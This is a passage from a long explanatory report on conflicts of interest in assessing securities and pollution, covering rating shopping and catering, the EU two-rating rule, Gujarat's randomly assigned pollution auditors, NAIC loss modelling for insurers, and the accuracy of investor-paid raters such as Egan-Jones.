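The fees also weaken the incentive to cater, but an agency that disappoints the arranger may still lose the fee for the final rating.

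The disclosure requirement may have been the more valuable half of the agreement, since investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model need to know only that the issuer requested a rating, not the grade itself. A requirement to list submissions is also easier to enforce than the SEC's abandoned 2009 proposal to publish preliminary ratings, because nobody has to decide whether an informal opinion counts as a rating. An arranger could still sound out an agency without formally submitting a deal, or choose an agency based on its record, as the companies Kronlund studied appear to have done.

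The agreement was never properly tested. It covered one type of security and three agencies, and the market for new private mortgage securities had almost disappeared by the time it began. European rules require broader disclosure. An agency must reveal the products submitted to it for a preliminary rating, even if the issuer never hires the agency.

### Europe's two-rating rule

The European Union reformed its rules in three stages. The first, in 2009, dealt with conflicts of interest and rating methods, and the second, in 2011, put agencies under the supervision of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The third, which took effect in 2013, requires issuers of structured products to obtain at least two ratings from independent agencies. Agencies must also send their ratings to ESMA, which publishes them online, except for those that investors have paid for.

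A second rating gives investors more information, but the issuer picks both agencies and can still consult three agencies and publish the two best ratings. A second rating also doesn't prevent catering, since both agencies want the arranger's next deal.

Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, looked for signs of both problems in 12,469 tranches from seven European countries, sold between 1998 and 2018. They studied the yield spread at the time of sale, which is the extra interest a tranche pays above a benchmark rate. If investors suspect shopping, they should demand a higher spread on tranches with fewer published ratings. If they suspect catering, they should demand a higher spread when the agencies agree, because the agreement may be artificial.

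Karimov and colleagues compared tranches from before 2008 with tranches from after 2013, leaving out the crisis and the years when the reforms were being phased in. They controlled for grade, size, maturity, asset type, issuer, country, year and other factors. The table shows their estimates as percentages, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Comparison | Difference in spread before 2008 | Difference in spread after 2013 |
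|---|---:|---:|
| Two or more ratings, compared with one | −19% | −3% (could be chance) |
| Three ratings, compared with one | −33% | −26% |
| Three ratings, compared with two | −22% | −26% |
| Agencies agree, compared with disagree | +19% | −1% (could be chance) |

They conclude that investors stopped worrying about catering after the reforms but still worried about shopping. A third rating is worth a lot to an issuer. On a €100 million tranche that would otherwise pay the sample's median spread of 0.65 percentage points, a 26% reduction saves about €170,000 a year. An issuer that goes without a third rating despite this saving may have been unable to get a good one.

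Something other than shopping could explain the advantage of a third rating. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, an extra rating raises a security's price even when nobody shops, because it reduces uncertainty. Issuers may also buy three ratings for deals that investors would have liked anyway. Karimov and colleagues tried to reduce this second problem by matching tranches with similar characteristics, and the advantage remained. But matching cannot remove differences that the data doesn't record, and it doesn't separate the effect of shopping from that of reduced uncertainty.

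The finding on catering is weaker. When Karimov and colleagues used matching, agreement between the agencies made no significant difference to spreads in either period taken separately. Without a clear effect before the reforms, it is hard to say that the reforms removed one. The test also reveals little about AAA tranches, although the American evidence of catering was strongest for AAA securities. Karimov and colleagues classed a tranche by its average grade, so a tranche with two ratings counted as AAA only if both agencies had given it AAA, which leaves no disagreement to compare. A fall in identical grades does support their conclusion. Agencies gave identical grades to about 85% of tranches with several ratings during the boom of 2001 to 2007, and to about 75% after the reforms.

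It is also unclear how much the two-rating rule changed. Many issuers already bought two ratings before it existed, and national authorities have enforced it unevenly. Of the 2,184 tranches from after 2013, 438 (20%) had only one rating in the data, compared with 13% before 2008. Karimov and colleagues put this down to incomplete compliance, but they counted only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Some of these issuers may have met the requirement by also hiring a smaller agency, such as DBRS. If so, some tranches in the "single-rating" group had two ratings, which could explain why the group's spreads were no longer clearly higher.

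After 2013, AAA tranches with two or more ratings still paid spreads about 17% lower than those with one, but there was no such gap below AAA. Karimov and colleagues suggest that buyers of lower-rated tranches rely less on ratings or have more confidence in the reforms. The data don't show whether the effect of a third rating also differed by grade. Its estimated effect below AAA was nearly as large as for AAA tranches, but so imprecise that it could have been zero.

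An earlier version of the paper, Karimov (2024), stated that the reforms had been effective against conflicts of interest. The 2025 article leaves open whether regulation or the crisis itself changed investors' behaviour. This caution is justified because the study has no comparison group of similar securities not covered by the reforms. In Owlett's small American sample, catering also seemed to fade after the crisis, even though the US had no two-rating rule, while shopping continued.

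## What happened where someone else picked the assessor

The United States never set up the rating board the Senate voted for, so nobody knows how assigned agencies would have graded structured products. The nearest evidence comes from outside the rating business. In India, a state regulator let researchers assign pollution auditors to factories at random, and false reports fell sharply. American insurance regulators stopped using agency ratings for mortgage securities and hired their own modellers, but insurers then held far less capital than the ratings would have required.

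### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

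To keep the auditors honest, the court required them to renew their certificates every two years, barred any firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off anyone who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) showed in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards failed. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, but plants paid $480 on average and could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements.

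To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot in boiler smoke, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 41% within the limit and 19% in that range.

The auditors' readings clustered just inside the limit, but the engineers' did not, so the auditors must have invented many of theirs. Clustering alone would not prove cheating, because a factory may clean up only as much as the law requires, just as an arranger may build a tranche with the smallest cushion that earns a AAA.

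### Changing who hired the auditor

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, giving more plants to audit firms with more certified teams.
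- They paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

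More auditors applied than the researchers needed. SEC staff had feared that rating agencies would stay out of an assignment scheme, but these auditors, who were competing for work at $480 an audit, had more to gain from joining than a large rating agency that already earns good fees from issuers.

| Late in the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
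|---|---:|---:|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust and soot readings that auditors put just inside the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings that engineers found just inside the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the remaining cluster just inside the limit suggests that some auditors still made up readings.

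Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is encouraging for proposals to assign rating agencies, but it also suggests that an agency might grade strictly when a board assigns it and generously when an arranger hires it. The Senate's scheme would have allowed both assigned ratings and ratings commissioned by the arranger on the same deal.

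Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audit. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the small change in air pollution could have been due to chance. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

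Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because an honest audit exposed mainly the worst polluters to severe penalties. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants more than ten times over, it did so in over 70%.

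Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they counted the cost of new pollution equipment but not the cost of running it.

### What each part contributed

Every plant in the new system got all of the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues looked for clues in the timing and in the firms that worked under both systems.

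The best clue comes from pay for accuracy, which began only in the second year. During the first year, the pollution that assigned auditors reported had been falling, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the new pay began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers also made new auditor assignments at that time, as they did each year, and showed auditors how the accuracy formula would have scored their first-year readings. Some auditors may have become more careful just because they had seen their scores.

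The evidence that the **repeat measurements** made reports more accurate is weaker. Late in the second year, the engineers also began to check plants that hired their own auditors. Auditors with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at these plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them.

**Higher pay** probably achieved little by itself. The new fee was about $420 more than plants had been paying, but taking the measurements properly cost about $520 more than inventing them. An auditor could still have made more money by inventing readings. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but auditors also needed the checks to give them a reason to do it.

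Duflo and colleagues offer only reasoning about what random assignment and payment from a central pool each contribute. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. They therefore argue that the parts depend on one another. This is plausible, but it means their results don't support using random assignment alone.

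The repeat measurements would be the hardest part for a rating board to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, but a second agency can only give another opinion on a AAA rating. Checking agencies' forecasts of pool losses against actual losses would be closer to a repeat measurement, but the board would wait years for the result instead of days.

### When the state took over the scheme

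The Gujarat board adopted random assignment statewide. Under its revised scheme of January 2015, auditors receive a set fee and academic experts recheck their work, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie, which funded the experiment, does not list pay for accuracy among the changes. Since March 2015, software has matched auditors with plants so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the choice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

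*Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's May 2022 report on air pollution, reviewed 26 environmental audits from 2017 to 2019. Only six gave the plant's total emissions, and five of those had calculated them incorrectly. The auditors' air samples also didn't match the board's own inspections or the readings from continuous monitors. The board had not asked the auditors about the missing figures, and the public couldn't see the audit reports. The Comptroller and Auditor General concluded that "the very purpose" of the scheme was defeated.

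These findings do not show that false reporting returned to its old level. The sample was small and included power stations, refineries and cement works, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, most of them in textiles. The state government replied that the legal limits apply to the concentration of a pollutant, not the total amount. But the findings show that an independent auditor achieves little if nobody acts on the report. The state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, while the board's workload was growing.

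Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. In 2017 the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to pick auditors at random and pay them itself, using a fixed yearly fee from each plant. The plants still provide the money but can't use it to reward a lenient auditor. However, plants that submit an audit no longer face routine inspections, so the board has fewer readings of its own to check against the auditor's.

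In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors. But they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which could let a factory choose its auditor. The rules leave the size of the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines. The National Productivity Council, which will run the scheme, reports that it had not yet opened applications for auditors in late May 2026.

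### Insurance regulators hire their own modellers

The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, sorts insurers' bonds into six designations, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest), each with a capital charge. Before 2009, agency ratings determined the designations of mortgage securities, as they still do for most bonds.

Because of mass downgrades of mortgage securities, this system would have required insurers to hold four times as much capital for these securities at the end of 2009 as a year earlier, according to Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*. The NAIC said it no longer trusted the ratings. It hired PIMCO, a large bond investor, to estimate the losses on residential mortgage securities and, a year later, BlackRock, another large investor, to do the same for commercial ones. BlackRock later took over the residential work too,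 according to GlobalCapital's *Blackrock takes RMBS contract from Pimco for NAIC modelling*.

Unlike the Senate's board, the NAIC used one firm to model each type of security instead of spreading the work among competing agencies. Neither the arranger nor the insurer had any say in the choice of firm. According to the NAIC, the modelling covered 22,000 residential securities in the first year. Before regulators adopted the economic assumptions for the commercial models, the NAIC published them for comment, so outsiders could dispute them.

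### How a loss estimate becomes a capital charge

The modeller estimates the loss on a bond in several economic scenarios and weights each loss by the scenario's probability. In an example from InsuranceAUM (2021), a bond with a face value of $100, rated CCC- (far below investment grade), loses nothing in the two milder scenarios, which have a combined probability of 65%. It loses $45.80 in a third scenario, which has a probability of 25%, and its full face value in a fourth, which has a probability of 10%. The expected loss is about $21.44, so the bond's "intrinsic price" is $78.56.

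The NAIC then compares the intrinsic price with the bond's book value, the value at which the insurer carries it in its accounts. If the book value is no higher than the intrinsic price, the bond gets designation 1. Otherwise the designation depends on the shortfall as a percentage of book value. The table uses the charges for life insurers at the time, which were 0.4%, 1.3%, 4.6%, 10%, 23% and 30% for designations 1 to 6.

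| Book value of the CCC- bond | Expected shortfall | Designation | Capital using the model | Capital using the rating |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $75 | None | 1 | $0.30 | $17.25 |
| $80 | 1.8% | 2 | $1.04 | $18.40 |
| $85 | 7.6% | 4 | $8.50 | $19.55 |
| $100 | 21.4% | 5 | $23.00 | $23.00 |

Taking book value into account makes sense because an insurer that paid full price for the bond and now carries it at $75 has already recorded a loss of $25. The old method did not account for this loss because it treated every holding as if the insurer carried it at face value.

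But writing a bond down to its expected value covers only the expected loss, and capital is supposed to cover losses worse than expected. In the example, an insurer holds 30 cents of capital against a bond with a book value of $75, and it has a 25% chance of losing a further $20.80 and a 10% chance of losing the whole $75.

Accounting rules had forced insurers to write down most of their riskier mortgage securities to market prices. For a typical security, the write-down was about as large as the modelled loss, so the capital requirement fell almost to zero.

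### Less capital and more junk

Becker and colleagues estimate that the change saved insurers more than $18 billion in capital by 2010, and that large life insurers benefited most.

Junk-rated bonds made up an average of 2.6% of insurers' mortgage securities between 2005 and 2008, and 22% in 2009. That jump came mostly from downgrades of bonds that insurers already owned. But by 2015 the share had risen to 34%, while the junk share of their other bonds stayed at about 5%. Insurers usually sell a bond when a downgrade raises its capital charge. After 2009 they still did this with other bonds, but they kept their downgraded mortgage securities.

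The crisis itself could have made mortgage securities harder to sell, so Becker and colleagues also compared securities just above and just below the thresholds between designations. For example, a life insurer's capital charge jumped from 1.3% to 4.6% when the expected shortfall passed 2.95%. Securities just either side of that line carry almost the same risk, yet life insurers were more likely to sell those with the higher charge. Across the five thresholds, the difference in the probability of sale ranged from 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that capital charges influenced what insurers kept, although it comes from the minority of securities that did not already qualify for designation 1.

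Life insurers also bought a larger share of newly issued mortgage securities, especially junk-rated ones. Few such securities were on sale, so these purchases added only modestly to the industry's risk. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* adds, in its 2022 journal version, that insurers with weaker finances, for which a thin capital cushion is most dangerous, were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

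None of this shows that PIMCO or BlackRock biased their estimates to please anyone. Their intrinsic prices tracked brokers' quotes fairly closely, with correlations of about 0.8. They averaged 86% of face value, compared with 81% for market prices, but Becker and colleagues attribute the gap to the method, which ignored lost interest payments and used an unsuitable discount rate. Even perfectly accurate estimates would not have fixed the larger problem, which was the NAIC's formula for turning an estimate into a capital charge.

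Becker and colleagues suggest that the NAIC may have adopted the formula because it gave in to the large life insurers, or because it wanted to prevent insurers from all selling at once in a falling market. The second motive would justify some temporary relief on old securities, but it doesn't explain why the NAIC gave new purchases the same treatment.

### Checks, budgets and a regulator who wants a strict answer

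In Gujarat, engineers checked auditors' readings often enough to matter. If each reading has a 20% chance of being measured again, and the draws are independent, the engineers have an 89% chance of checking at least one of ten invented readings. If each reading had only a 2% chance, that would fall to 18%.

The insurance regulators had a weaker check. PIMCO and BlackRock modelled different kinds of security, so the NAIC couldn't compare their estimates for the same bond. Once BlackRock had both contracts, there was no second modeller. A regulator in this position could pay another firm to model a random sample of bonds. It could also publish how far the estimates were from market prices and, later, from actual losses.

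In both cases, the assessor's pay came from **a budget that the assessed party did not control**. The source of the money matters less, as long as the assessed party can't raise, cut or redirect it, so Odisha can charge factories for their own audits. But the assessor then depends on whoever does control the budget. A modeller that wants the NAIC to renew its contract has a reason to give the answers the NAIC wants.

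The arrangement therefore needs a regulator that wants strict assessments. The Gujarat board was at least willing to punish gross violations, and had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. When the NAIC chose a new method, it already knew that the old one would produce bad results for the companies its members supervise.

Regulators can also tighten such a system easily. In November 2012 an NAIC task force voted 11 to 2 for modelling assumptions that would require more capital, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *NAIC Approves New Valuation Model for RMBS, CMBS Requiring Higher Capital Requirements* (2012). The proposal it considered put more weight on the pessimistic scenarios. A small shift of this kind can raise the capital requirement sharply. In the CCC- example, moving ten percentage points of probability from a mild scenario to the worst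 one lowers the intrinsic price to $68.56, so an insurer with a book value of $75 would have to hold $7.50 in capital instead of $0.30.

The NAIC later gave each modelled security issued since 2013 a single designation, regardless of the insurer's book value, which ended the 2009 formula's most generous feature for those bonds. In January 2026, modelled designations still required less capital than agency ratings would have, according to the asset manager AAM's *NAIC's Updated Grid and Bond Designations* (2026). The models may understate risk or the agencies may overstate it, and only losses in a future downturn will show which.

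But modelling does not always favour insurers. The NAIC has planned to extend it to collateralised loan obligations, which are tranches of pooled corporate loans, from the end of 2026. AAM's *A New Era for Insurer Investments* forecasts little change for AAA tranches but much higher capital charges for the lowest ones. A regulator could make leniency harder by deciding which losses the capital must cover, such as those in all but the worst 5% of scenarios, before anyone has calculated which insurers would gain.

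## How investor-paid raters work and how accurate they are

In Gujarat and at the NAIC, a public authority picked the assessor. The other main remedy is for investors to pay for ratings, as they did before the 1970s. Only a few small agencies have sold ratings to investors in recent decades, and most of the evidence concerns two of them, Egan-Jones and Rapid Ratings. Nearly all the evidence is about company debt, so it is little help in judging investor-paid ratings of structured products, where rating shopping does the most damage.

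### What a subscriber buys

An investor-paid agency usually sells subscriptions to fund managers, banks and insurers. It chooses which companies to rate and needs no invitation from them. It also has to stop its ratings from spreading, since investors who can see them for free have no reason to subscribe. An issuer-paid agency wants its ratings to spread, because the issuer wants every possible buyer to see a good rating.

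Companies rarely share confidential information with an agency they have not hired. Egan-Jones has relied on public information for its subscription ratings. Rapid Ratings uses software to derive ratings from audited accounts, and its staff have no contact with the companies. This approach keeps costs down and gives companies little chance to apply pressure, but the agency never sees the plans and forecasts that managers show a hired agency.

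That may matter little for a large listed company, because its accounts and share price are public. But to rate a mortgage security, an investor-paid agency needs the private loan data on the Rule 17g-5 websites, which are open only to SEC-registered agencies.

Investor-paid raters have small staffs. The SEC alleged that Sean Egan, the founder of Egan-Jones, was its primary and at times only research analyst, according to SEC Actions' *Rating Agency and Found Charged With Misrepresentations*. Yet Egan-Jones announced ratings on 1,502 companies between 1999 and 2017, compared with 1,432 for S&P, 645 for Moody's and 502 for Fitch, according to Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023) in *Asymmetric trading responses to credit rating announcements from issuer- versus investor-paid rating agencies*. A small firm that covers that many companies probably spends little time on each.

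### Egan-Jones from 1995 to 2013

Egan co-founded the agency in 1995. For its first twelve years it had no SEC recognition, so its ratings had no regulatory use and investors bought them only for information. In December 2007 it registered as an NRSRO for financial institutions, insurance companies and corporate issuers, and it continued to charge investors.

In July 2008 Egan-Jones applied to add asset-backed and government securities to its SEC registration. It said it had 150 outstanding ratings of asset-backed issuers and 50 of governments, and had been rating both since 1995. According to the SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars* (2013), the firm had issued no such ratings before it applied. In January 2013 the SEC revoked the two registrations for at least 18 months. Egan and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. One of the firm's managers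 pointed out in the Associated Press' *SEC settles with Egan-Jones over gov't ratings* (2013) that it could still rate these securities without the SEC's recognition.

The order did not concern the accuracy of the firm's company ratings, and the firm kept its registration for those. But the case shows that when an agency doesn't publish its ratings, outsiders can't easily check how long it has been producing them. As a safeguard, the SEC required certifications from institutional investors who had used the ratings, but it alleged that these were also inaccurate because the investors had never received ratings of this kind.

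Investor payment also left other conflicts of interest in place. In *Egan-Jones Ratings Co. and Sean Egan Charged with Making Material Misrepresentations to SEC* (2012), the SEC alleged, among other things, that Egan-Jones let two analysts help rate issuers whose securities they owned, and that it misstated what it knew about its subscribers' positions.

### Checking the early warnings

Egan-Jones's reputation rests largely on warnings about companies that later failed. In a press release, Egan-Jones (2026) says it was ahead of the older agencies on Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers. The release gives no dates or grades, so readers can't tell how early or how strong the warnings were.

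The large agencies' lateness is better documented. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness…* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013) reports that they rated all three companies investment grade until days before bankruptcy. S&P put Lehman's A rating on watch on 9 September 2008, and Moody's did the same with its A2 rating a day later. When Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, Moody's cut its rating by ten notches to B3, and S&P moved it to "selective default". A rival that downgraded Lehman at almost any time that summer would have been ahead of both agencies.

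Warnings about famous failures would be weak evidence of accuracy even if their dates were well documented, because the agency picks the examples. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies fail in a year. One agency warns about 60 companies, 15 of which fail, and another warns about 300, 19 of which fail. The second agency can cite more correct warnings, but only about 6% of its warnings were right, compared with 25% for the first.

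Egan-Jones says on its web page *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* that researchers at Stanford and Michigan found its ratings to be "frequently up to 237 days ahead" of Moody's and S&P. The 237 days is the longest lead, which may be far from typical. The same page excerpts a more careful result from a 2003 paper by Richard Johnson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, who studied ratings near the investment-grade boundary. When S&P changed a company's rating, the new rating was correlated with the one Egan-Jones had given at least ten weeks earlier.

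Egan-Jones tended to downgrade issuers before the large agencies did, but its lead later narrowed. Berwart and colleagues used ratings from July 1997 to December 2007 to test whether one agency's past actions helped predict another's. Earlier studies, with data up to mid-2002, had found that Egan-Jones's downgrades predicted those of the large agencies but not the reverse. With the later years included, the prediction worked in both directions. After Egan-Jones downgraded an issuer, the large agencies were more likely to do the same for up to six months, and after they downgraded one, Egan-Jones was more likely to follow for up to four months. Berwart and colleagues think the large agencies began to act sooner because of pressure from Congress and the SEC after 2002.

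### When S&P began charging issuers

Egan-Jones and S&P differ in many ways besides who pays them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of payment. The early 1970s provide a cleaner test because Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P didn't until July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's grades on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before July 1974, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's on the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why the gap closed, because it would have raised Moody's grades too.

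The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. It reduced the yield by roughly 0.10 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its grades only on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This looks like catering, and shopping can't explain it because Jiang and colleagues compared two grades on the same bond, neither of which the issuer had hidden.

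But the comparison doesn't establish which agency was right before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same episode the opposite way, finding that agencies that adopted issuer payment became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that investors paid. One possible reason is that a company that pays for its rating also supplies more information. If S&P had been rating companies lower because it knew too little about them, better information would have raised its ratings on average. Higher fees might also have paid for more analysis, which could explain why those bonds gained most.

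The study by Jiang and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that who pays affects the grade, and weaker evidence that the new grades were wrong. A more recent comparison, a 2012 paper by Strobl and Xia that Egan-Jones excerpts, supports the catering explanation. They found that S&P was more likely to rate a company higher than Egan-Jones did when S&P's conflict of interest was severe. Their signs of a severe conflict included heavy short-term debt, which the company would soon have to replace, and a new chief executive.

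The effect Jiang and colleagues measured is also small compared with the failures of 2008, when mortgage securities fell from AAA to junk. A bad model would have misjudged those securities no matter who paid for the rating. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not alone make them accurate.

### What Egan-Jones's coverage did to S&P's ratings

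An investor-paid agency may be useful even to people who never see its ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. The sample included 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014).

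Xia checked S&P's ratings against a default probability estimated from a company's share price and debts. The method treats a company as defaulting when its assets are worth less than its debts. In a simplified version, a company has assets of $100 million, debts of $70 million and an annual standard deviation in asset value of 15%. Its assets exceed its debts by $30 million, or two standard deviations, so the chance of default within a year is about 2%. If the assets fall to $85 million, the gap shrinks to 1.2 standard deviations and the chance of default rises to about 12%, so a responsive rating should fall.

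After Egan-Jones began its coverage, S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in this probability. Share prices also fell further over three days when S&P announced a downgrade, which suggests its downgrades contained more news. Upgrades produced no statistically significant reaction.

S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If S&P had simply been copying, it should have followed higher ratings too. More likely, it feared for its reputation if a company failed after a rival had issued a lower rating that the public, or at least many large investors, had seen.

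Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, and may have tended to add them just as their credit risk was becoming more newsworthy. Part of the sample also overlaps with the years when Congress and the SEC were pressing the large agencies to improve. A general change in S&P's behaviour is a less likely explanation, though, because Egan-Jones began covering different companies at different times. Ratings that are updated quickly also score better on Xia's measure, because it moves whenever the share price does.

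This result is the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found when Fitch expanded. Competition from Fitch pushed S&P to be generous because a company unhappy with S&P could hire Fitch. Companies could not hire Egan-Jones, so a low grade from it pushed S&P to be careful. Nguyen and colleagues cite similar evidence from China, where nine issuer-paid agencies inflated their ratings less after China Bond Rating, which combines investor payment with a public-utility model, entered the market in 2010.

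Coverage by an investor-paid agency may also change how companies behave. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, particularly where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings. This suggests that a small investor-paid agency can be worth having alongside issuer-paid ones. Unsolicited ratings under Rule 17g-5 were meant to have the same effect, but nobody pays agencies to produce them.

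### Whether faster ratings are more accurate

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings and found that Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk, as measured by the accuracy ratio.

This ratio is based on every possible pair of one company that defaulted and one that did not. If the defaulter had the lower grade in 85% of the pairs and the higher grade in 15%, the ratio is 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Because the ratio measures only the order of the grades, it doesn't show whether they are too high overall.

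The results for Egan-Jones are less favourable. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared its corporate ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. They conclude that neither way of paying produces stricter or more accurate ratings than the other.

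Qin and Zhou did find that Egan-Jones updates its ratings more often and makes fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but is also more likely to reverse itself. We would expect this from an agency that values speed over stability. Suppose bad news hits 100 companies, of which 40 keep getting worse and 60 recover within six months. An agency that acts at once downgrades all 100 and later reverses 60 of those downgrades. An agency that waits six months makes only 40 downgrades and reverses none, but all 40 are six months late. A trader would prefer the first agency, while an insurer whose capital requirement rises with every downgrade would probably prefer the second.

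Speed might therefore reflect what customers want, without any dishonesty at the slower agency. Three pieces of evidence help to separate the explanations:

- **Regulation.** Moody's might avoid frequent changes because so many rules depended on its grades, while Egan-Jones had no such worry before it registered. But Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2016), in *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?*, found that Egan-Jones remained timelier than Moody's after its registration in 2007. Registration alone did not make it behave like an issuer-paid agency.
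- **A preference for stability.** Cornaggia and Cornaggia allowed for Moody's aversion to changing its ratings and found that it still lagged behind Rapid Ratings. Stability thus accounts for some of the delay at most.
- **Upgrades.** An agency that delayed only to please issuers would be slow to downgrade and quick to upgrade. Yet Berwart and colleagues found that Egan-Jones kept its lead on upgrades after 2002, when its lead on downgrades had weakened. General caution explains slow upgrades better than a conflict of interest does.

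There is good evidence that subscriber-paid agencies often update their ratings faster than issuer-paid ones, but not that they are generally more accurate. The effect of who pays is also hard to separate completely from the effect of what the rating is for, because subscribers choose an agency partly for its speed. Subscriber-paid agencies also use different information and methods. The clearest effect of payment itself is still the rise in S&P's grades after it began charging issuers in 1974.

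Studies of the market's response are also mixed. Berwart and colleagues found that share prices fell most after downgrades by Egan-Jones, while Qin and Zhou found stronger reactions to rating changes by issuer-paid agencies. A downgrade can force some investors to sell, so a strong reaction doesn't always mean better information.

### Why too few investors subscribe

Investor-paid agencies remain very small, which may seem odd if their subscribers get faster warnings. Skreta and Veldkamp show why in a variant of their model in which each investor decides whether to buy a rating. Bias falls because investors use the ratings they buy to decide how much to bid, so they have no reason to ignore bad news. Some investors may want an inflated grade to satisfy a rule about what they can hold, but they would still bid according to what they know. Adding more agencies does no harm, since issuers don't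 choose among them.

But other investors can learn from the subscribers without paying. When subscribers bid less for a security, its price falls, and everyone else can infer that the rating was poor. In the model, the most that an investor will pay for a rating is

(1 / 2ρ) × ln(1 + V / N),

where ρ is the investor's aversion to risk, V is the uncertainty about the rating that remains after looking at the price, and N is the uncertainty about the security that even the rating can't resolve. As more investors subscribe, the price reveals more, so V falls and a subscription becomes less valuable.

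The agency's costs work in the opposite direction, because producing a rating costs the same however many investors buy it. Competing agencies therefore charge each subscriber c/λ, where c is the cost per investor in the market and λ is the share of investors who subscribe, so the price rises as that share falls.

In a simplified example, a rating costs $100,000 to produce and 50 investors might want it. The rating is worth $8,000 to a sole subscriber, and its value to each subscriber falls by $150 with every additional one.

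| Number of subscribers | Price to each | Value to each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $6,650 |
| 18 | $5,556 | $5,450 |
| 19 | $5,263 | $5,300 |
| 35 | $2,857 | $2,900 |
| 36 | $2,778 | $2,750 |

With 35 subscribers, the market works, and the other 15 investors learn what they can from asset prices. But if membership drops below 19, the subscription price exceeds what the ratings are worth to each subscriber, so more subscribers leave and the price rises again until nobody is left. No investor would then restart the service alone, because it would cost $100,000 and be worth $8,000. Skreta and Veldkamp note that asset prices in such a market could be less accurate than under issuer payment, since even biased ratings contain some information.

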